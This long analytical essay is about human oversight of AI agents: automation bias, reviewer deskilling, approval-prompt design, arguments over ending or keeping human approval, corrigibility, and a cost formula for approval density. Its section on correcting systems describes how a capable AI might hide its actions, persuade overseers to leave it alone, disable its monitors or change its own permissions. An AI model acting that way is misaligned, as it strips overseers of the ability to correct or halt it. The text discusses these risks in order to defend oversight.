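The researchers also tested whether explanations help by randomly assigning 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone, according to The Hospitalist. The explanation was a heat map showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. Adding it increased the gain from the accurate model to 4.4 points. It didn't help clinicians recover when the model was biased, even if the map highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density.

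Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Systems in clinical use have a far lower error rate than 12 in 40, so the drop in accuracy may not be the same size in hospitals.

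People can also trust an AI too much when it flags nothing. In a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, the readers working alone caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark. When they worked with the AI, they caught 39%. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. If the effect holds for agents, it is a weakness of escalation, because a supervisor who expects the agent to pass on difficult cases may look less carefully at the rest.

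Training people about AI may not be enough. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect. The problem may also not be specific to AI. In an experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

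### Losing track of the work

Bainbridge's central irony is that the more advanced an automatic system becomes, the more crucial its human operator may be. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the rest to people, including emergencies. Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft, where an operator might watch an automated process for weeks and then have to take over within minutes.

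To do that, the operator needs what psychologists call situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act quickly without that preparation can use only minimal information. A reviewer who returns from other work to a single approval prompt is in a similar position.

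Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed people missing errors made by an agent that browses the web. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, each ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two people realised this, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

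Bainbridge describes a further problem that better displays can't fix. A company installs an automatic system because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator can't verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

### Losing the skill

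A person who rarely does a job herself may also forget how to do it. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. She worried particularly about the next generation of people monitoring automated plants, who, unlike the first, would never have had the chance to learn to run the plant by hand.

The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A 2025 study at four Polish centres, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI for other procedures, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6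 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's prompts and searched less thoroughly without them. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, and the patients, the season or something else at the centres could have changed between the two periods. The association remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but adjustment can't rule out causes that nobody recorded.

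In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
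| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each procedure, and some of these doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have depended on it. The studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian figures would not show a decline in finding very small growths. So far, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, and the evidence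 that people do worse without a tool they are used to is somewhat stronger.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves prompts all day has fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives or do the underlying work, the activities that would prepare her to judge the next prompt.

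Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training on their approvals could produce agents that give smoother summaries with less to check, which would make errors even harder to notice. They present this loop as a risk, not something anyone has observed in full.

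The evidence for this argument is uneven. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports a decline within a session, but it can't show one over months or years. The claim of lasting damage to critical thinking is based partly on people's own reports and on early research into brain activity during essay writing.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is still running. Experienced Claude Code users do seem to have adapted, by approving fewer steps and interrupting more often, but nobody has shown that they catch more errors this way.

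Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to software and working conditions. In the shop, the software could prompt the clerk to record her own decision before it shows the agent's. It could also batch related refunds and check whether each amount matches the order, so that she can concentrate on what needs judgement. Her employer could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly handle complaints without AI. Bainbridge similarly recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The employer should also stop rewarding the clerk for the number of refunds she clears.

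Most of these proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, so their effect on agents is uncertain. One is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which should keep them from anchoring on it. In the 2025 trial with a customised GPT-4, doctors who gave their opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's first. That trial measured overall accuracy, so the method may still help when the AI is wrong.

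An employer can also test a clerk's error detection directly by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the clerk stops. If the clerk misses several in a row, the employer could give them a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. An employer might limit this loss of trust by telling the clerk right after each test that the error was planted. Mitchell and colleagues worry that managers could use such monitoring for surveillance or turn it into a performance target.

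### What improves review

The content of an approval prompt greatly affects how well people catch errors. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, such as sending a file to someone outside the company. Each volunteer used one of four displays to judge six safe requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

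| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

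The detection rate rose from 45% with the simplest prompt to 76% with the last one, which summarised the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps. Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

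Better prompts take more time and effort to review. A person who handles 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the short description and 55 with the summary of consequences. Participants also rated the work with the summary much more demanding. Because half of all requests were unsafe, they had good reason to stay alert. A clerk who sees one wrong refund a month might soon start approving requests without reading even the better prompt.

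Some improvements make people more confident without making them more accurate. After observing the aquarium task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three designs for summarizing an agent's work in a study with 12 people. Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

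The researchers then built the checklist into a new display and tested it against the standard one with 12 other people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and took just under four minutes per answer on average. Judging by the reported averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They found the errors faster with the new one, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. This is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague.

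*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. A clerk could then focus on the refunds the shop can't recover.

Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single commands, so reviewing plans may be a better use of people's attention. It would also come early enough to prevent some failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the error became visible was 67% of the run's length. A person approving a late step may therefore see a sensible action based on a much earlier mistake.

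Users who approve an agent's plan would still miss many errors. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 37 errors arose while the agents were defining the task or deciding what to do, and 34 arose while they were carrying out an action. An agent can also depart from the plan its user approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and so paid less attention to what it did.

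## Should human oversight stay once agents outperform people?

On many tasks, an AI working alone already does better than a person and an AI working together, and human reviewers catch only some errors. Some researchers and executives think human approval should end once agents are reliable enough. Others believe people must keep a role for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as having someone accountable for harm.

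Arguments for permanent human oversight can defend people's approval of every action, their power to stop and redirect the agent, or their responsibility for the result, but few defend all three.

### The case for a transition

Review takes time, and it prevents less harm as agents improve. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, write the trade-off as a formula for the usefulness of an agent system:

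U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a successful task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of people's time, and C_e is the cost of errors, including damage to reputation and to society. More human involvement should raise S and lower C_e, but it also raises C_h. The best level of involvement is the one that makes U largest. As agents improve, people have fewer errors to prevent but their time costs the same, so the best level of involvement falls.

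Zou and colleagues wrote their paper to defend human involvement, yet they accept this conclusion. They argue that teams of people and agents should come before agents working alone, because agents were too unreliable to work alone in 2025. Some critics object that reviewers are slow, and they reply that an agent can do most subtasks by itself and involve people only at critical points. They answer the objection that human feedback is often wrong by pointing out that people know things about the context that models lack. This last reply is weaker when the AI has better access to records, because a person adds less when the AI has the same information.

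The formula also has no term for a customer's wish to have a person hear her complaint, though it counts a wrong refund as a cost. Anyone who uses it to decide how long oversight should last is assuming that oversight exists to improve results.

There is also a moral argument for a transition. Suppose an AI makes harmful mistakes with 20 of every 1,000 patients when it works alone, and with 30 when doctors must approve its decisions. Requiring approval then harms ten more patients per 1,000. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others think along these lines. On this view, if AI has proved better than people at treating illness or averting disasters, keeping people in control would be unreasonable and perhaps morally wrong. Supporters draw a comparison with self-driving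 cars, saying these should replace most human driving once statistics show that the cars are safer.

Organisations may remove people before the condition holds. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without any employee's involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread and, if nobody replied, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those an employee had reviewed.

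Supporters of a transition can fairly reply that MIDAS was never better than a person, so nobody should have let it act alone. But Michigan's officials presumably thought it worked. The moral argument needs evidence from the place where the agent will be used, because a good average in a trial doesn't show how it will treat the next thousand people. Where that evidence exists, I see no accuracy-based reason to keep approvals that make results worse.

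### How a reviewer can give false assurance

Employees had looked at those accusations and 44% were still false, which also suggests that human review can miss many errors. Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, explain why lawmakers still turn to a human reviewer so readily. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

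People and algorithms may not keep their separate strengths when they work together, because automation changes the person's job. A clerk who was good at calming angry customers now has to stay alert while checking hundreds of correct refunds from an agent, which people do badly. She may slow the agent down and add her own biases without having enough time to use what she knows about the customer. Lawmakers can overlook this when they require a person in the loop because an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and people are good at context.

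In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined about forty such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Worse, he argued, the policies help governments justify faulty or controversial algorithms. An official criticized for using a system like MIDAS can point to the employee who signs off on its decisions, without addressing whether the system should be used at all.

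Some US laws require very little human review. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) surveys US laws and bills on the subject. Under some proposals, a business would not have to disclose that it used AI if a person had reviewed the document, so a quick glance would be enough to avoid disclosure.

One answer is to require better review. A California bill in Khan's survey would require an employer to compile independent evidence before acting on an algorithm's recommendation to fire someone. A Washington bill would do much the same for school discipline. These rules give the reviewer a specific task, and they are a better model than a rule that only requires "human involvement". They also take far more work per decision, so they suit a few dismissals a year but not 200 refunds a day.

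Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that people can perform the planned oversight. The public would then review the case. Crootof and colleagues similarly want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement of people, software and working conditions. They don't say whether a person or an algorithm should decide, partly because they can't agree. They write that Price expects medical AI to do enormous good and thinks doctors often won't improve it, while Crootof has written about the horrific mistakes that autonomous weapons will make.

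The criticism is a reason not to assume that an approval gate works, but it doesn't show that the agent should act alone. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped one dangerous command in seven. A gate with that success rate still helps if the organisation keeps its other safeguards, but it does harm if managers drop them because a person is checking.

### Blame without control

When an approved action goes wrong, the records show who approved it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

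Crootof and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials didn't cover it adequately.

In the other case, the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel in 2017, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let one steering station take control from another unnoticed. An on-screen notice showed which station was steering, but the type was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version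 of the system on its destroyers.

A clerk who approves refunds all day has much less at stake, but her position is similar. She can't investigate each one, and her name is on all of them.

This may be an argument for treating reviewers fairly rather than removing them. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can legitimately be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Lawmakers can also limit the blame directly. One California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

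But as agents get faster and more complex, fewer reviewers will meet those four conditions. If no clerk could have understood the action in the time allowed, whoever decided to deploy the agent on those terms is responsible. The crumple zone is therefore a strong objection to routine approvals, but a weaker one to giving an engineer the authority to halt the agent, provided her employer doesn't punish her for halting it or for failing to foresee what nobody could.

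### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play. Sorting these roles by how they change as agents become more accurate shows how much of the case for human oversight remains.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Effect of a more accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix decisions that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Less to correct |
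| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Still needed while failures are possible |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Still needed if people don't accept the agent's reasons |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | No direct effect |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | No direct effect |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | No direct effect, but the benefit was symbolic |
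| Friction | Slow the system down | Still useful where speed does harm |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | Jobs become more expensive to protect |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Less needed if the system is easier to use |

Two of the surviving roles, slowing systems down and preserving jobs, support approving every action, but only weakly. Crootof and colleagues point out that requiring a person to approve each trade would slow high-frequency trading, but a timer would also slow it and cost less. Approvals also create work, which unions have good reason to care about. However, keeping doctors in the loop to preserve their jobs might injure more patients, and most people don't want to save the part of a job that involves clicking "approve". A government that wants to protect employment can do so openly, without calling it a safety measure.

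### Someone to answer for harm

An agent can't pay compensation, lose a professional licence or go to prison. Even if agents injure fewer patients than doctors do, an injured patient's family still needs a person or organisation to explain what happened and make amends.

The law could meet this need without a human reviewer. Courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective kettle that no employee inspected, and they could likewise hold a hospital liable for harm its agent causes. An insurer would pay the family, and the hospital would have a financial reason to choose a safer agent.

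Compensating an injured patient doesn't protect the next one from the same injury, however. Someone also has to find the cause and change the system, which takes records of what the agent did and an employee with the authority to act on them. The argument from accountability supports holding people responsible afterwards and giving them enough power over the agent to make that responsibility real. It gives little support to requiring approval for each action. Approvals can even obscure who is responsible, because a manager who chose an unsuitable agent can blame the clerk who approved its actions.

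### A decision made by a person

The best-known version of the claim that some decisions belong to people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Decisions about small purchases, such as a $60 kettle, would rarely qualify.

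An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. European data-protection authorities said in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so passing the score to a clerk doesn't necessarily avoid the rule.

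Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak argument for such rights. The strong argument is that letting a machine make an important decision about someone reduces her to her data, and that only a human decision respects her as a person. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls this view "anachronistic". It is also hard to see how a tired official who makes a worse decision, or one who approves the machine's answer without reading it, shows a defendant respect.

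The weak argument is more persuasive. A person deserves a chance to explain her circumstances, hear reasons and contest the result, and a human reviewer is often the one who can give her that chance. An agent might someday do this as well, but for now many people would not accept it. In a 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data affected their views far more, so putting a human in charge may not remove the distrust.

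Neither argument requires human approval of every action. The strong one would require a person to make a small number of important decisions about people. The weak one allows a bank to refuse 1,000 loans automatically, as long as the 50 applicants who object can reach someone with the power to approve their loans. A right to a human decision on request also respects applicants who would prefer a machine to decide. But some people won't know they can ask, or will be too ill or frightened to do so, and a human decision by default may be the only real protection for them.

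### Choosing the goals

A shop's owner has to decide how generous a refund policy should be, however well an agent predicts what it will cost. A city faces the same kind of choice between lower taxes and more buses.

A capable AI might learn people's values from what they say and do, perhaps more consistently than people could state those values themselves. Mills notes that Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, on a basis that could derive from human values. If such a system predicted everyone's wishes correctly, asking them might seem like a waste of time.

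Amodei himself gave a good reply in November 2026, when he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Even a perfect forecast can't replace an election, because voters can change their minds during the campaign and can remove the winner later.

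People can choose goals before the agent starts and revise them after seeing the results, so this reason mainly supports the power to redirect the agent. Approval makes sense when the instructions leave a choice open. The agent should then ask, as Zou and colleagues recommend for ambiguous requests, and the shop owner can turn her answer into a rule for next time.

People may keep the formal right to choose but lose the understanding they need to use it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that, within 20 years, people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If a shop owner can't tell why her agent changed suppliers, her power to set its goals is much less useful. Regular explanations that she can check against the accounts might restore her understanding, but approving each purchase wouldn't.

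### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will have trouble each day, and the others can take some of their patients. Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals use copies of one model, and a shared flaw makes the copies fail together. Then every hospital will be in trouble at once on about one day in 100. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, so comparing the average accuracy of agents and doctors would not show this difference.

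People can serve as a check because they don't all fail in the same way. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

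But the comparison worked because the systems were separate, so a second AI might also be able to provide it. People's mistakes aren't independent either, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and cases that mislead an AI often mislead the person checking it. An organisation could get some of the same protection by using models from several companies.

When models from other companies check an agent's work, the protection they add depends on how differently the models fail. Someone has to measure this, because the companies may train on much of the same data. Until then, human reviewers remain useful because they may catch mistakes that the models share, especially if they have evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For example, a doctor who examines the patient provides a better check than one who only reads the agent's summary.

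Approvals are a poor defence here. A doctor at each of the 1,000 hospitals would see one plausible proposal, without knowing that the same odd recommendation had appeared at all the others. An auditor comparing results across hospitals could notice the pattern, but would need the power to halt every copy of the agent quickly. The hospitals would also need another way to treat patients in the meantime.

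### Keeping skills for an emergency

That other way requires people who can still do the work. This is the resilience role in Crootof and colleagues' list, and it gets harder to fill as agents improve because people get less practice. So far, the evidence that using AI makes doctors lose skills permanently is weak. But it comes from doctors who trained without AI, so it can't show what will happen to doctors who have never worked without it.

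Society has abandoned many skills without regret. Few engineers can use a slide rule, for example, and a company would waste money by employing a team of those who can in case every calculator failed. Keeping staff on standby in case agents fail is also expensive, and if agents fail once a decade, most of those staff will retire without being needed.

The harm caused by an agent outage varies widely between jobs. A shop can delay refunds for two days, but a hospital has to treat heart attacks immediately. It makes sense to preserve human skills where the work is urgent and no other system can take over, and to let them fade elsewhere. An organisation can decide which skills to preserve by asking what would happen if the agent were unavailable for a week.

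Approving an agent's proposals does little to preserve a skill. A doctor has to make diagnoses herself to stay good at diagnosis, so the need for human skills in an emergency is a reason to give people regular work without AI and the power to take over. A person who takes over also needs information that doesn't depend on the part that has failed. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, trained operators uncovered the reactor core partly because their instruments showed an open valve as closed and none showed whether water covered the core.

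### Correcting a system whose aims may be wrong

The reasons so far apply even to an agent that tries to do what people want. But a powerful agent might pursue something else, because its training rewarded the wrong behaviour or its developers described the goal badly. It could perform extremely well on tests and still do great harm. People would need to be able to stop it, change it and prevent it from resisting. Researchers call an agent that accepts such correction "corrigible".

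Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that humans should always keep some control over AI agents, even over an AI with general human-level abilities. They describe five levels of agent, ranging from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does to one that creates and runs new code. At the levels between, developers still determine which functions exist, even if the model chooses when and how to use them. Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the development of "fully autonomous" agents, which can write and execute code beyond limits that people have set, because such agents could override human control.

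The paper's position is narrower than its title suggests. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs inside a closed test environment stays within set limits, so it could pass the paper's test even if nobody approves its actions. The paper bases its claim that risk rises with autonomy on a review of products and earlier research, and doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. The claim is plausible for security, since an agent with more tools can do more damage, but it doesn't establish how much control is enough.

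People should still be able to halt an agent that outperforms them, because without that ability there may be no way to limit the damage if its aims are wrong. If its aims are right, a needless halt usually wastes some time and money. Human intervention can sometimes do more harm than that. People may make things worse by interfering with a system whose aims are good, a careless or corrupt official could misuse the off switch, and stopping an agent that runs a power grid could itself be dangerous. These risks are reasons to divide authority among several people and to design a safe way to stop the agent, not to give up the ability to halt it.

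A deeper objection is that the switch might not work. A capable enough system could hide what it is doing or persuade its overseers to leave it alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to oversee. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. If so, a switch can give false assurance, as an approval gate can. Removing the switch wouldn't make the system any safer, so the sensible response is to keep it and give agents less power until overseers can show that it works.

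This reason for keeping the power to correct a system would be much weaker if researchers could prove that the system's aims were right and would stay right. But the question comes up again with each new model and each round of training, so it is hard to name a date when that power should end.

This is the strongest argument for permanently keeping the power to stop and redirect agents. It also supports requiring approval for a short list of actions that could destroy that power, such as an agent changing its own permissions, disabling its monitors or training its successor. Approval has to come before these actions because a person can't stop an agent that has already disabled her controls. The argument doesn't support requiring approval for routine actions such as reading a customer's order.

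### Where companies and governments stand

AI companies began arguing publicly about this in November 2026. Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. In February, Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI after taking time to adapt, but that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future. Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

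On the day the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it. Amodei called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" but described his view of automating tasks as "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He accepted that society may need to limit how independently AI builds the next AI systems, and that some uses may have to slow down or stop while people adapt to job losses.

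Castro notes that Altman had used the same words, "terrible idea", about a gradual handover of society's future. The rivals seem to agree about governance, and all of them sell products that automate longer and longer tasks. Their distinction between automating tasks and handing over governance leaves out the cases in between. For example, an agent that assigns hospital beds completes a task, but it also decides who gets care first. The hospital still has to decide whether a person must approve the agent's list or only set the rules and hear appeals.

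*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft code, released in September 2026, that should guide the company's model development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published by THE Journal that month, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules protect people's power to stop a model, but an agent could follow them all while taking thousands of actions that nobody approved.

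The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most explicit political call for permanent human control on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027. His concern was the development of AI itself. In a committee transcript reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute, which says that companies now use AI to build their next models and that it is highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do this without any human involvement. A principle aimed at that danger need not cover whether an AI agent can issue a refund without approval, and governments that sign it could still disagree about which decisions a doctor or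 a judge has to make in person.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that superintelligence is the right starting point for policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, agents will outperform people at some tasks before others. A company might safely drop human approval for code that passes a thorough set of tests years before it lets an agent settle a dispute between two employees.

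## How can the right number of approvals be calculated?

An organisation that keeps people involved still has to choose which of an agent's actions need their approval. Reviewing an action takes someone's time and delays the work, while skipping the review risks a loss. Comparing the two gives a rule for whether to review a single action, and applying that rule to every action gives the approval density.

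### A rule for one action

Suppose an agent books business trips. A wrong booking costs $200 to fix. A clerk's check costs $5, including the delay, and catches 80% of wrong bookings. If 50 of 1,000 bookings are wrong, checking them all costs $5,000 and stops 40 errors, saving $8,000. If 20 are wrong, the checks still cost $5,000 but stop only 16 errors, saving $3,200. The checks are worth paying for at an error rate of 5% but not at 2%.

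To find where they break even, let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, d the detection rate and c the cost of a review. A review prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the threshold:

p* = c / (d × L)

For the bookings, the threshold p* is 5 / (0.8 × 200), or 3.1%. The approval density is the share of actions whose risk is above the threshold. If 700 of the 1,000 bookings are simple trips with a 0.5% risk of error, 200 have a connection and a 2% risk, and 100 are group trips with a 6% risk, only the group trips need approval, and the density is 10%. If better software cuts the cost of a check to $2, the threshold falls to 1.25%, the trips with a connection also need approval, and the density rises to 30%.

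The loss can depend on which way the agent errs. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) apply this kind of rule, which they call standard, to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They treat missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad as a review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction that the river is safe needs review when its risk of error exceeds 1%, while a prediction that it is too warm needs review only when that risk exceeds 33%.

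Reviewers also reject actions that were correct. Let f be the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks and B the cost of each. The threshold becomes

p* = (c + f × B) / (d × L + f × B)

If the clerk blocks 5% of good bookings, and each of those costs an extra $40 because the fare goes up before someone rebooks it, the threshold rises from 3.1% to 4.3%.

A reviewer who redoes the work can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, counts this as a separate outcome of review. Under Lonkar's rule, review is worthwhile only if the machine's risk of error exceeds the risk that remains after review by more than c/L. A bookkeeper who gets 1% of invoices wrong when she retypes them should therefore not retype any invoice that the software has less than a 1% chance of misreading, even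 if her time costs nothing.

### Why high stakes need better review

Now suppose an agent pays suppliers, and a mistake sends $50,000 to a fraudster. A careful check costs $50 because a finance manager has to call the supplier. The loss is 250 times as large as the loss from a booking mistake and the check costs ten times as much, so the threshold is 25 times lower.

| | Booking | Payment, careful reviewer | Payment, poor reviewer |
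|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review (c) | $5 | $50 | $50 |
| Loss from an error (L) | $200 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 80% | 13.6% |
| Threshold (p*) | 3.1% | 0.125% | 0.74% |

The 13.6% used for the poor reviewer is the rate at which testers rejected a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. This low rate raises the threshold almost sixfold, so the formula leads to fewer reviews when reviewers perform poorly.

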